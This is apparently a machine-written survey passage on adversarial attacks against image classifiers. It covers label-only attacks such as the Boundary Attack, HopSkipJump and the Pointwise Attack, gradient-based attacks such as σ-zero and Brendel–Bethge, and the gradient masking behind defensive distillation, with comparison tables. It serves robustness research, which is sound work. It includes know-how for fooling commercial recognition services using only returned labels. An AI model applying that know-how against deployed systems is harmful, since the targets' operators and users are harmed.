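### The comparison with gradient-based attacks

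Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner on five undefended networks. They used 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. The score is the median squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values. In millionths, the untargeted results were:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Inception-v3, ImageNet |
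|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |

Squaring exaggerates the differences. To get the plain L2 distance on MNIST, multiply the score by 784 and take the square root, with pixel values on a range of width 1:

| Attack | Median L2 distance on MNIST |
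|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.3 |
| Boundary | 1.7 |

FGSM's score is 19 times Carlini–Wagner's, but its distance is only 4.4 times as long.

The ranking changes with the model. Carlini–Wagner found the shortest distance on MNIST but came third on the other four networks. DeepFool came first on all three ImageNet networks, and the Boundary Attack came first on CIFAR-10, just ahead of DeepFool. The Boundary Attack was first or second on every network, and its distance was at most 28% longer than the shortest.

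Carlini–Wagner's third-place results may be largely due to Brendel and colleagues running the original code with its default settings. On ResNet-50, its score corresponds to a distance of about 0.18, assuming 224×224 colour images. When some of the same researchers later tuned the attack for each image, they found a median of 0.14 on a ResNet-50. That would be much closer to the Boundary Attack's 0.12, although the two tests used different numbers of images.

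The CIFAR-10 result holds up better. The Boundary Attack's score there corresponds to a distance of 0.13, which matches DDN's median on a network of the same design. An attack that uses labels alone can therefore match good gradient-based attacks on an undefended network if it runs long enough.

In targeted attacks, Carlini–Wagner found closer adversarial examples than the Boundary Attack on all three networks in the comparison. The Boundary Attack's distances were 16% longer on MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on VGG-19.

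Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities. The attack used only the name that each model returned. For a few images the score was as low as on the ImageNet networks, but most scores were between 0.001 and 0.01, which makes the distances at least 100 times longer. The changes were still hard to see in most of the pictures. The longer distances could mean that the commercial models are more robust, or only that the attack had not come as close to the minimum.

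### The cost

The attacks differ far more in cost than in distance. Brendel and colleagues counted the passes through ResNet-50 that each attack made, averaged over 20 images:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 7 | 37 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Boundary | 1,200,000 | 0 |

A forward pass computes one prediction. DeepFool needs more backward passes than forward passes because it computes a gradient for each class it considers. The Boundary Attack makes nearly 40 times as many total passes as Carlini–Wagner.

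Most of this effort goes into the last part of the search. Measuring distance requires that part, but Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants a change too small to notice needs far fewer steps. In one targeted attack that started from a picture of a dalmatian, the image clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the model still labelled it a dalmatian.

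### HopSkipJump

When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, it learns nothing from it except, over many steps, whether δ and ε are too large. But a rejected step also shows on which side of the boundary a nearby point lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used this information to estimate the direction of the boundary. Each iteration of their attack, HopSkipJump, has four steps:

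1. Search along the line between the current adversarial image and the original, halving the interval each time, until the image is almost on the boundary.
2. Query the model at B random points very close to the image and average their directions, counting those with a wrong label as positive and those with the correct label as negative.
3. Move the image in the resulting direction, which points roughly perpendicularly away from the boundary. The first step to try has length d/√t, where t is the number of the iteration. Halve it until the label is wrong.
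4. Return to the first step.

If u_b is the direction to the b-th random point, φ_b is 1 for a wrong label and −1 for the correct one, and φ̄ is the average of all the φ_b, the estimate in the second step is

> v = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ (φ_b − φ̄) · u_b

Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when most of the points fall on the same side. The number of points starts at 100 and grows with √t.

In the example with the flat boundary at u = 1, a perfect estimate at (1, 1) would point along u. The first step has length 1.41 and leads to (2.41, 1). The line from there to the original crosses the boundary at (1, 0.41), so one iteration reduces the distance from 1.41 to 1.08.

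Real estimates are much worse than this. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, worked out how well an average of this kind lines up with the true gradient. Their formula is for a related attack, but it is also approximately right for HopSkipJump. With q random directions and n pixel values, where q is much smaller than n, the expected cosine of the angle is about

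> √(2q / (πn))

With 100 directions, this gives a cosine of about 0.29 on MNIST but only 0.02 on a 224×224 colour image, an angle of almost 89 degrees. That is still ten times the cosine from a single random direction, because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of directions.

The distance to the random points matters too. The first step never puts the image exactly on the boundary, and if the points are closer to the image than the remaining gap, they all get the same label and the average is useless. HopSkipJump sets this distance to d divided by the number of pixel values, or about 0.0026 for an MNIST image with d = 2, and makes the first step accurate enough to match. This precision becomes a weakness when a model's answers are partly random, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the attack to such models.

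Chen and colleagues prove that, with the true gradient of a smooth two-class model, their iteration converges to a point where the change is perpendicular to the boundary. Such a point can still be a poor local minimum. The proof also requires the steps to shrink slightly faster than the 1/√t rate used in the attack.

In their experiments, the median L2 distances for untargeted attacks after a fixed number of queries were:

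| Network | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

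HopSkipJump is far better with few queries, but on MNIST the Boundary Attack has almost caught up after 20,000. On ImageNet, neither attack is close to converging. HopSkipJump had not converged after 25,000 queries, and its distance of 0.84 is about seven times the 0.12 that the Boundary Attack reached on a ResNet-50 with 1.2 million queries. A distance from a label-only attack on ImageNet therefore means little without the number of queries, because it can depend more on the query budget than on the model.

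Chen and colleagues describe untargeted HopSkipJump as comparable with Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. However, their Carlini–Wagner figure comes from a different network and is the mean for a random target class, which is three times the mean for the easiest class.

HopSkipJump also has an L∞ version, which moves every pixel by the same amount in the estimated direction and then limits the largest change. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, its median L∞ distance was 0.007, compared with 0.030 for the Boundary Attack, which minimises only L2.

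### Label-only attacks since HopSkipJump

Many later attacks use geometry to reduce the number of queries they need. *CGBA* (2023) also estimates the perpendicular to the boundary, but then searches along a semicircle between the original image and the current boundary point. If the boundary is flat and the estimate is exact, the semicircle crosses the boundary at the point nearest the original image. In the example, the semicircle between (0, 0) and (1, 1) passes through (1, 0), so one search would find the minimum. *Triangle Attack* (2021) picks a random plane through the original image and the current one, without estimating a direction, and adjusts the angles of a triangle in that plane until the third corner is adversarial.

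Other attacks search over directions instead of walking along the boundary. Let g(θ) be the distance at which the label first changes along a straight line from the original image in direction θ. The minimal adversarial distance is the smallest value of g over all directions. Calculating g takes many queries because it requires a search along the line. Sign-OPT avoids most of these queries. To test whether a slightly different direction is better, it moves the current distance g(θ) in the new direction and checks the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction. This test takes one query but doesn't show how much closer the boundary is.

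The attack proposed by Ma and colleagues, Prior-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models to this search and measures how useful each one is on the target model. They tested it against earlier attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. On a vision transformer (ViT), a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches, the mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks included:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
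|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 37.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 51.1 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| SurFree | 28.2 | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Triangle Attack | 12.8 | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Prior-OPT, two substitute models | 26.5 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Triangle Attack is the best of these at 1,000 queries and the worst at 10,000. It searches only a restricted set of patterns, which may explain both results, since a smaller space is quicker to search but may not contain the nearest adversarial example. Sign-OPT starts slowly but overtakes HopSkipJump by 5,000 queries. Prior-OPT does best in the end, but it needs the gradients of two other networks, so it doesn't rely on labels alone.

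*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the search over directions. Its ARS-OPT-S attack reached a mean L2 distance of 3.99 after 10,000 queries on a Swin Transformer, another patch-based network. For the same type of network and number of queries, Ma and colleagues reported 9.90 for Sign-OPT, 4.90 for Prior-OPT with two substitute models, and 2.58 for Prior-OPT with five. The two papers' SurFree figures for another network match, so they probably used the same test.

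Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, mix the current direction with the perpendicular to the boundary. They increase the perpendicular's weight until the boundary is as far away in the mixed direction as in the current one, then use two thirds of that weight, which they found to be nearly optimal. They also try to detect and escape local minima, which matters more for measuring distance than saving queries does. They report that their attack beats earlier ones on most of the datasets and models they tried.

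No attack wins everywhere, however. Duwe, Münz and Hoos (2026), in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, compared five label-only attacks on 200 images per network with 30,000 queries each. Their own attack, DACES, draws a group of random changes, keeps the best ones and uses them to decide where to draw the next group. On ImageNet it searches for a coarse pattern and enlarges it to the size of the image. They scored each attack by the area under its curve of distance against queries, so a lower score is better. In thousands, some of the results were:

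| Network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 108 | 123 | 378 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90 | 85 | 79 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 214 | 218 | 103 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-101 | 185 | 363 | 715 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 21 | 5.5 | 25 |

CGBA-H is a variant of CGBA for strongly curved boundaries. It was the best attack on the ViT by a factor of two, but the worst of the three on the ResNets. HopSkipJump, the oldest of the five attacks, was the best on three of the four networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

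Duwe and colleagues also took the shortest distance that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image. These distances averaged 1.44, or 2.26 when DACES was left out. Four good attacks with 30,000 queries each therefore overstated the distance by more than half.

Much of this research aims to use few queries, because a commercial service may limit them or notice thousands of similar images. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), for example, looks for the nearest boundary only within a discrete set of changes. Researchers who measure their own model have no such limit, so the distance after a million queries matters more to them than the distance after a thousand, but few of these comparisons go beyond 30,000.

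### The Brendel–Bethge attack

An attacker with full access to the model can also walk along the boundary, using gradients to choose the steps. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) proposed such an attack, now usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack. It starts from the image in the dataset closest to the original that the model puts in a different class, then searches along the line between the two images for the boundary.

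At each point x̃ on the walk, the attack computes the lead a(x̃) of the correct class over its strongest rival and the gradient b of that lead. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the best step s:

> minimise ‖x̃ + s − x‖ₚ subject to a(x̃) + b · s = 0, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r and x̃ + s ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The first condition puts the new point on the linear approximation of the boundary, and the second keeps the step short enough for that approximation to be useful. In the flat-boundary example, the gradient at (1, 1) shows that only u affects the lead. The attack therefore keeps u fixed and reduces v, and with a step limit of 0.5 it reaches the nearest point in two steps. The Boundary Attack would need many random attempts to get there.

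This formulation has no constant c to search for, and it works for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It also uses gradients only near the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expected them to be most reliable.

They tested the attack on 1,000 images per network. Every attack had five repetitions and a range of settings, up to 96 for Carlini–Wagner. The median L2 distances for untargeted attacks were:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel–Bethge |
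|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained against L∞ changes | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet at 64×64, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

Logit pairing is a variant of adversarial training. On four of the six networks, the new attack improved on the better of the other two by 10% or less. The large gains were on the first two MNIST networks. On the first, Carlini–Wagner's distance was almost three times as long even after all the tuning, so bad settings alone don't explain its poor result there.

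The L∞ version also reduced accuracy more than PGD did on all six networks, at budgets where the best attack fooled about half of the images. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 network but 14 points on ResNet-50.

The L2 version of the Brendel–Bethge attack came close to its final distance after only 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often needed several hundred. These queries can include gradients, so their counts aren't directly comparable with those of label-only attacks. Still, gradients can save many queries. On ResNet-50, the Brendel–Bethge attack reached a median of 0.13, almost the same as the 0.12 for which the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries.

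## The Pointwise Attack: counting changed pixels

The Pointwise Attack of Schott and colleagues uses only the predicted label, like the Boundary Attack, but it minimises L0, the number of changed pixels. It starts from a noisy image that the model misclassifies and returns pixels to their original values one at a time. On some adversarially trained networks, this simple method changes far fewer pixels than gradient-based attacks do.

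### Why L0 needs its own attacks

Moving a changed pixel closer to its original value reduces the L2 distance, but the number of changed pixels drops only when the pixel returns exactly to that value. The gradient of this count is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't be used to choose which change to remove.

Trying every combination is impractical because an MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and each set allows many brightness values. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

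L0 also puts no limit on how much each pixel can change, so the result is often a few conspicuous dots. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) treats L0 attacks as a test of how well a model handles failed pixels or large local changes, such as a sticker on an object or dirt on a windscreen.

### Resetting one pixel at a time

The attack has three steps:

1. Add salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the model gives a wrong label.
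2. Go through the changed pixels and reset each one to its original value. If the label is still wrong, keep the reset. Otherwise, put the change back.
3. Repeat the second step until no pixel can be reset.

On the ordinary MNIST network that Schott and colleagues tested, noise alone had to change a median of 44 pixels to cause an error, and the full attack reduced this to 9. Resetting also takes few queries, at most 44 + 43 + … + 1 = 990 when starting from 44 changed pixels.

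The order in which the attack tests the pixels can affect the result. Suppose a network labels an image "3" with a lead of 0.9 over "8", and noise has changed five pixels. The changes reduce the lead by these amounts, which add up:

> A: 0.6, B: 0.5, C: 0.35, D: 0.35, E: 0.35

The total is 2.15, and the label stays wrong as long as the total is above 0.9. Here are two possible orders:

| Step | Order A, B, C, D, E | Order C, D, E, A, B |
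|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reset A, total 1.55 | Reset C, total 1.80 |
| 2 | Reset B, total 1.05 | Reset D, total 1.45 |
| 3 | Keep C (0.70 without it) | Reset E, total 1.10 |
| 4 | Keep D (0.70 without it) | Keep A (0.50 without it) |
| 5 | Keep E (0.70 without it) | Keep B (0.60 without it) |
| Pixels left | 3 | 2 |

In both cases the attack stops because resetting any single remaining pixel would restore the correct label, but only the second result is the smallest possible. In the first order, the attack resets A while the other changes are still enough to keep the label wrong, and without A no two of them are enough.

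With a random order, the attack has a 40% chance of resetting A and ending with three changed pixels. The chance that ten runs all end this way is about 1 in 10,000. Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times on each image for their L0 results, as did Croce and Hein.

Repeating the attack helps less when the noise misses the right pixels. The attack can't change pixels that the noise left unchanged, and in L0 it can only reset a changed pixel to its original value. Noise on 44 pixels of an MNIST image covers only 946 of the 306,936 possible pairs of pixels. If changing one particular pair would fool the model, a run has about a 0.3% chance of including it, and ten runs have about a 3% chance. The attack presumably works as well as it does because most images have many small sets of pixels that cause an error, and it only has to find one.

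Ten runs may sometimes be too few. Schott and colleagues tested a version of their classifier that turns every pixel black or white. They found a median of 36.5 changed pixels with the Pointwise Attack, and 36.0 when they also counted a separate noise attack that does not reset any pixels. Plain noise must therefore have found a smaller change on at least a few images.

### Choosing pixels with gradients

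The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack also removes pixels, but it uses gradients to choose them. In the five-pixel example, it would remove C, D and E and keep A and B, whatever order the pixels were in. After each removal, it can also adjust the remaining pixels to compensate.

These advantages depend on gradients that give a good estimate of each pixel's contribution. Croce and Hein compared several L0 attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a Network in Network model for each dataset. Their figures count a colour pixel once:

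| Attack | MNIST, success rate | MNIST, median pixels | CIFAR-10, success rate | CIFAR-10, median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise, ten runs | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

SparseFool, from a group that includes two of DeepFool's inventors, minimises L1 instead of L0, and CornerSearch is Croce and Hein's own attack. The Pointwise Attack needed far fewer pixels than the three attacks that use gradients. Carlini–Wagner did suspiciously poorly, though, with a mean of 46 pixels on MNIST, whereas Carlini and Wagner reported 8.5 for the easiest target class on their own network. The networks differ, but the settings or the software may explain part of the large gap.

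### What its L2 distances mean

The Pointwise Attack can also report an L2 distance. Schott and colleagues released the attack through the Foolbox software library, where a binary search, on by default, moves each changed value as close to the original as the wrong label allows. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.pointwise_attack* (2019), a separate version from Huawei's machine-learning software, shows how this can work. It resets pixels in random order until none can be reset. For each value still changed, it then halves the interval between that value and its original ten times, which locates the point where the label changes to within about a thousandth of the starting interval.

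If the two remaining pixels in the example, A and B, have each changed by 1, the L2 distance is 1.41. The total is 0.2 more than needed, so the search can shrink A's change to about 0.67, which reduces the distance to 1.20. B's change then has to stay at 1, although sharing the reduction between the two pixels would reduce the distance to 1.15.

The result is a valid upper bound on the minimal L2 distance, but usually a loose one, because a short L2 change spreads over many pixels. In the earlier linear example, where each of the 784 pixels has a weight of plus or minus 0.1, the shortest L2 change that closes the gap of 0.9 has length 0.32 and alters every pixel. An attack that alters as few pixels as possible would change nine pixels by 1 each, which gives an L2 distance of 3.

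Schott and colleagues found a similar difference on their ordinary MNIST network, where the median L2 distance was 3.4 for the Pointwise Attack and 1.2 for the Boundary Attack. The L2 figures seem to come from single runs. No pixel can change by more than 1, so a distance of 3.4 requires at least 12 changed pixels. The median after ten runs was 9, so repeating the attack probably lowered the count.

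The Pointwise Attack did better in L2 on networks that first turn every pixel black or white. On one of these, its median distance was 1.9, compared with 3.3 for the Boundary Attack. Brightening a black pixel has no effect on such a network until it reaches 0.5, so most of a change spread over the whole image does nothing. The Pointwise Attack's binary search stops each changed pixel just past this threshold, and the other pixels keep their original values.

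### CornerSearch and PGD₀

CornerSearch builds up a set of changed pixels instead of starting with a large set and reducing it. It is a score-based attack, so it can measure how much a change helps even when the label stays the same. It first tries setting each pixel, one at a time, to every extreme value. A greyscale pixel has two such values, black and white, which makes 1,568 queries on MNIST. A colour pixel has eight, the combinations of fully on and fully off in the three colours, which makes 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10.

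If no single change fools the model, CornerSearch ranks the changes by how much each one helps a given wrong class. It then combines random selections from the top 100, first two at a time, then three, and so on up to 50. The chance of drawing the change at rank i from the top N is

> P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the first change is 199 times as likely as the last. The attack tries 1,000 combinations of each size for every class and stops at the first success. It draws each combination afresh, so an early bad choice can't trap the search as resetting A did. It can use up to 10,000 queries for each set size on a ten-class problem, and it fails on any image that needs more than 50 changed pixels.

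On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, CornerSearch needed to change a median of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, compared with 101 for SparseFool. It succeeded on 93% of the images and took about 55 times as long as SparseFool.

Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to a fixed budget of k pixels. After each gradient step, their PGD₀ keeps the k pixels with the most useful changes and resets the rest. With a budget of 15 pixels, the attacks left these robust accuracies on 500 MNIST images:

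| Network | Pointwise | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Trained against L∞ changes | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L2 changes | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| Trained against L0 changes | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |

With changes of 15 pixels, the Pointwise Attack fooled the network trained against L∞ changes on nearly every image, though the network would seem almost immune to such changes if judged by SparseFool alone. On the network trained against L2 changes, the Pointwise Attack left more than twice the robust accuracy that PGD₀ did. PGD₀ did worst on the network trained against L0 changes, but that network was trained on examples from that attack and may resist PGD₀ in particular.

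On CIFAR-10, CornerSearch was the strongest of the four attacks on every network. With 10 pixels, it reduced the standard network's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with 15.2% for the Pointwise Attack.

### Random search with scores

*Sparse-RS* (2020) uses random search within a fixed budget. At each step it draws a random modification of the current image and keeps it only if it lowers the objective, such as the correct class's lead. The search needs no gradient, so it can enforce a rule like "at most k changed pixels" by drawing only modifications that obey it. A draw can also swap a changed pixel for an unchanged one, which the Pointwise Attack can't do.

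A search that uses only predicted labels can't rank modifications this way. Like the Pointwise Attack, it has to keep the image misclassified and measure progress by the number of changed pixels.

### σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues found a way to use gradient descent for L0. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

> Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Small changes now have a gradient that pushes them towards zero. The attack divides this sum by the number of values in the image and adds it to the logit gap used in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gap is zero once the label is wrong, so the search alternates between fooling the model and reducing the number of changed values, without having to find a constant c.

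The smooth sum alone would leave many tiny changes that still count in L0. After each step, σ-zero therefore resets every value whose change is below a threshold, which starts at 0.3. It raises the threshold when the image is adversarial and lowers it when it isn't. A reset value can change again at the next step, so σ-zero can undo a bad removal, while the Pointwise and Carlini–Wagner attacks cannot.

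Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other attacks on 18 networks. Some of the median L0 distances, which count each colour value separately, were:

| Network | FMN | Brendel–Bethge, starting from a dataset image | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with DDN | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| MNIST, trained with TRADES | 24 | 89 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ changes | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 changes | 52 | 34 | 32 |
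| ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

On the ImageNet network, σ-zero took about one second per image and Brendel–Bethge took almost four minutes. Brendel–Bethge's results depended heavily on the starting point. On the MNIST network trained with TRADES, the default start gave a median of 18 instead of 89. On the first CIFAR-10 network, the default start failed so often that the median was infinite.

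Some networks could still be fooled just as often without gradients. On the TRADES network with a budget of 24 pixels, Sparse-RS, a random search, fooled the model on 98.9% of images, compared with 98.1% for σ-zero and 61.9% for PGD₀. Cinà and colleagues name only one network on which a fixed-budget attack beat σ-zero, but their figures show Sparse-RS slightly ahead on the TRADES network too. Sparse-RS fell behind on larger images. With 100 changed values, it fooled one robust ImageNet network on 45.9% of images, compared with 78.8% for σ-zero.

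### Is the Pointwise Attack still a strong measure?

The Pointwise Attack alone is no longer a strong measure of L0 robustness. CornerSearch found smaller medians on both datasets, and PGD₀ did much better on two of the four MNIST networks. Cinà and colleagues did not include the Pointwise Attack in their comparison, so their results don't show how far σ-zero improves on it. On colour images, the Foolbox and MindSpore versions of the attack reset each colour value separately, which doesn't necessarily minimise the number of changed pixels.

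The Pointwise Attack is still worth running alongside gradient-based attacks, because a network like the one trained against L∞ changes can look far more robust than it is when tested only with gradient-based attacks. Some newer attacks also work by trimming a larger change. *Sparse patches adversarial attacks via extrapolating point-wise information* (2024) trims dense adversarial changes point by point and reports significant improvements over earlier sparse attacks.

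The Pointwise Attack can also do this kind of trimming. In Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, it starts from salt-and-pepper noise by default, but a user can supply any misclassified image instead, including the result of another attack. If that result has 16 changed pixels, checking whether any of them can be reset takes at most 136 queries, and the number of changed pixels cannot increase.

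## Why gradient-based and decision-based attacks disagree

If two attacks return different distances for the same image in the same norm, the shorter one is closer to the true minimum, and the other attack has missed a closer adversarial example. Gradient-based attacks miss nearby adversarial examples when the model's gradients don't lead to the boundary. Decision-based attacks don't need gradients, but they can run out of queries, get stuck in a poor minimum, or fail because the model's labels change from one call to the next. A gradient-based attack has more information and should find the shorter distance, so when a decision-based attack finds it instead, this usually suggests a problem with the gradients.

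### Defensive distillation

The classic case of gradient masking is defensive distillation, a defence from Papernot and colleagues. It uses a softmax with an adjustable temperature T, where z stands for the logits:

> softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
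2. Run it on the training images at that temperature and record the probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design, also at that temperature, to reproduce these probabilities.
4. Use the second network at a temperature of 1.

Carlini and Wagner recount that in the original tests on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100.

Most of this apparent robustness came from rounding. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

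Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 500. A temperature of 100 reduces this lead to 5, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%. At a temperature of 1, its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds the probability to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also becomes zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in.

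The temperature does not change a given network's decision boundary, because dividing all the logits by the same number keeps them in the same order. The second network's boundary can still differ from an ordinary network's, since it learned from different targets.

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the logits instead of the probabilities, and it succeeded on every image. The older optimisation method from Szegedy and colleagues also worked again once Carlini and Wagner had it minimise the logit gap. DeepFool had failed too. They blame the vanishing gradient of the probabilities, which suggests that they ran DeepFool on the probabilities. On the logits, the factor of 100 would cancel out of its steps. FGSM reportedly still failed after the logits were scaled back down, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why.

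Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at distillation temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured the mean distance to the adversarial examples their attack found on each network. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so on MNIST a higher temperature stopped the older attacks without making the network more robust.

### How far the boundary moved

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled networks, giving it only the predicted label. FGSM failed on both networks, while the Boundary Attack found these median distances. The scores are mean squared changes, and the last two columns convert them to plain L2 distances:

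| Dataset | Score, ordinary | Score, distilled | L2, ordinary | L2, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Brendel and colleagues call the sizes of the changes "fairly similar" for the two kinds of network. That description fits MNIST, where the distance grew by 8%, but not CIFAR-10, where the score more than doubled and the distance grew by about 50%.

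Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern with a gradient-based attack. For the easiest target class, distillation raised their mean L2 distance from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation added almost no value, which also seems too dismissive for CIFAR-10. Two very different attacks found longer distances on CIFAR-10 after distillation, so the decision boundary probably did move away from the images. The evidence is thin, though, because both distances are upper bounds, Brendel and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's training code, and the temperature experiment covered only MNIST.

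Still, a distance of 0.36 is only about half of what good attacks find on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. The 0.5% success rate had made the network look much more robust.

### Other causes of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can mask gradients, and a remedy for each:

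| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An operation with no useful derivative, or numerical instability | Rounding each pixel to a few levels | Keep the operation when computing the prediction, but put a smooth approximation in its place when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Resizing the image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Very deep computation | Cleaning the image in a long loop before classifying it | Search only among images that the loop leaves alone, or approximate the loop when computing the gradient |

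To see how the first remedy works, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero. But rounding changes each pixel by at most 0.05, so the rounded image is close to the original. The attack can therefore take the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and use it as if there had been no rounding. Each step is slightly wrong, and the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

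Numerical instability can arise by accident. One published defence took the exponential of its outputs and then the logarithm, which mathematically changes nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of any number above about 89 overflows. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that removing both operations was enough to break the defence.

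Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. The remedies defeated six completely and one partly. Some of the changes in accuracy, all at an L∞ budget of 0.031, were:

| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy after the new attack |
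|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving each image towards more probable ones, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against a weak attack and never learned to resist a stronger one. The original results had also contained a warning, since adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while an attack with full access to the defended network left it at 80%.

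The two defences that didn't mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the accuracy of either one below the reported level.

### Why a decision-based distance can be too long

Decision-based attacks have other weaknesses, but rounding or a long cleaning loop does not affect them, because the predicted label is still available.

The two kinds of attack probably disagree most often because the decision-based attack is given too few queries. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations at an L∞ budget of 8/255, while attacks without gradients may well need over 100,000 queries. Most comparisons of decision-based attacks use far fewer.

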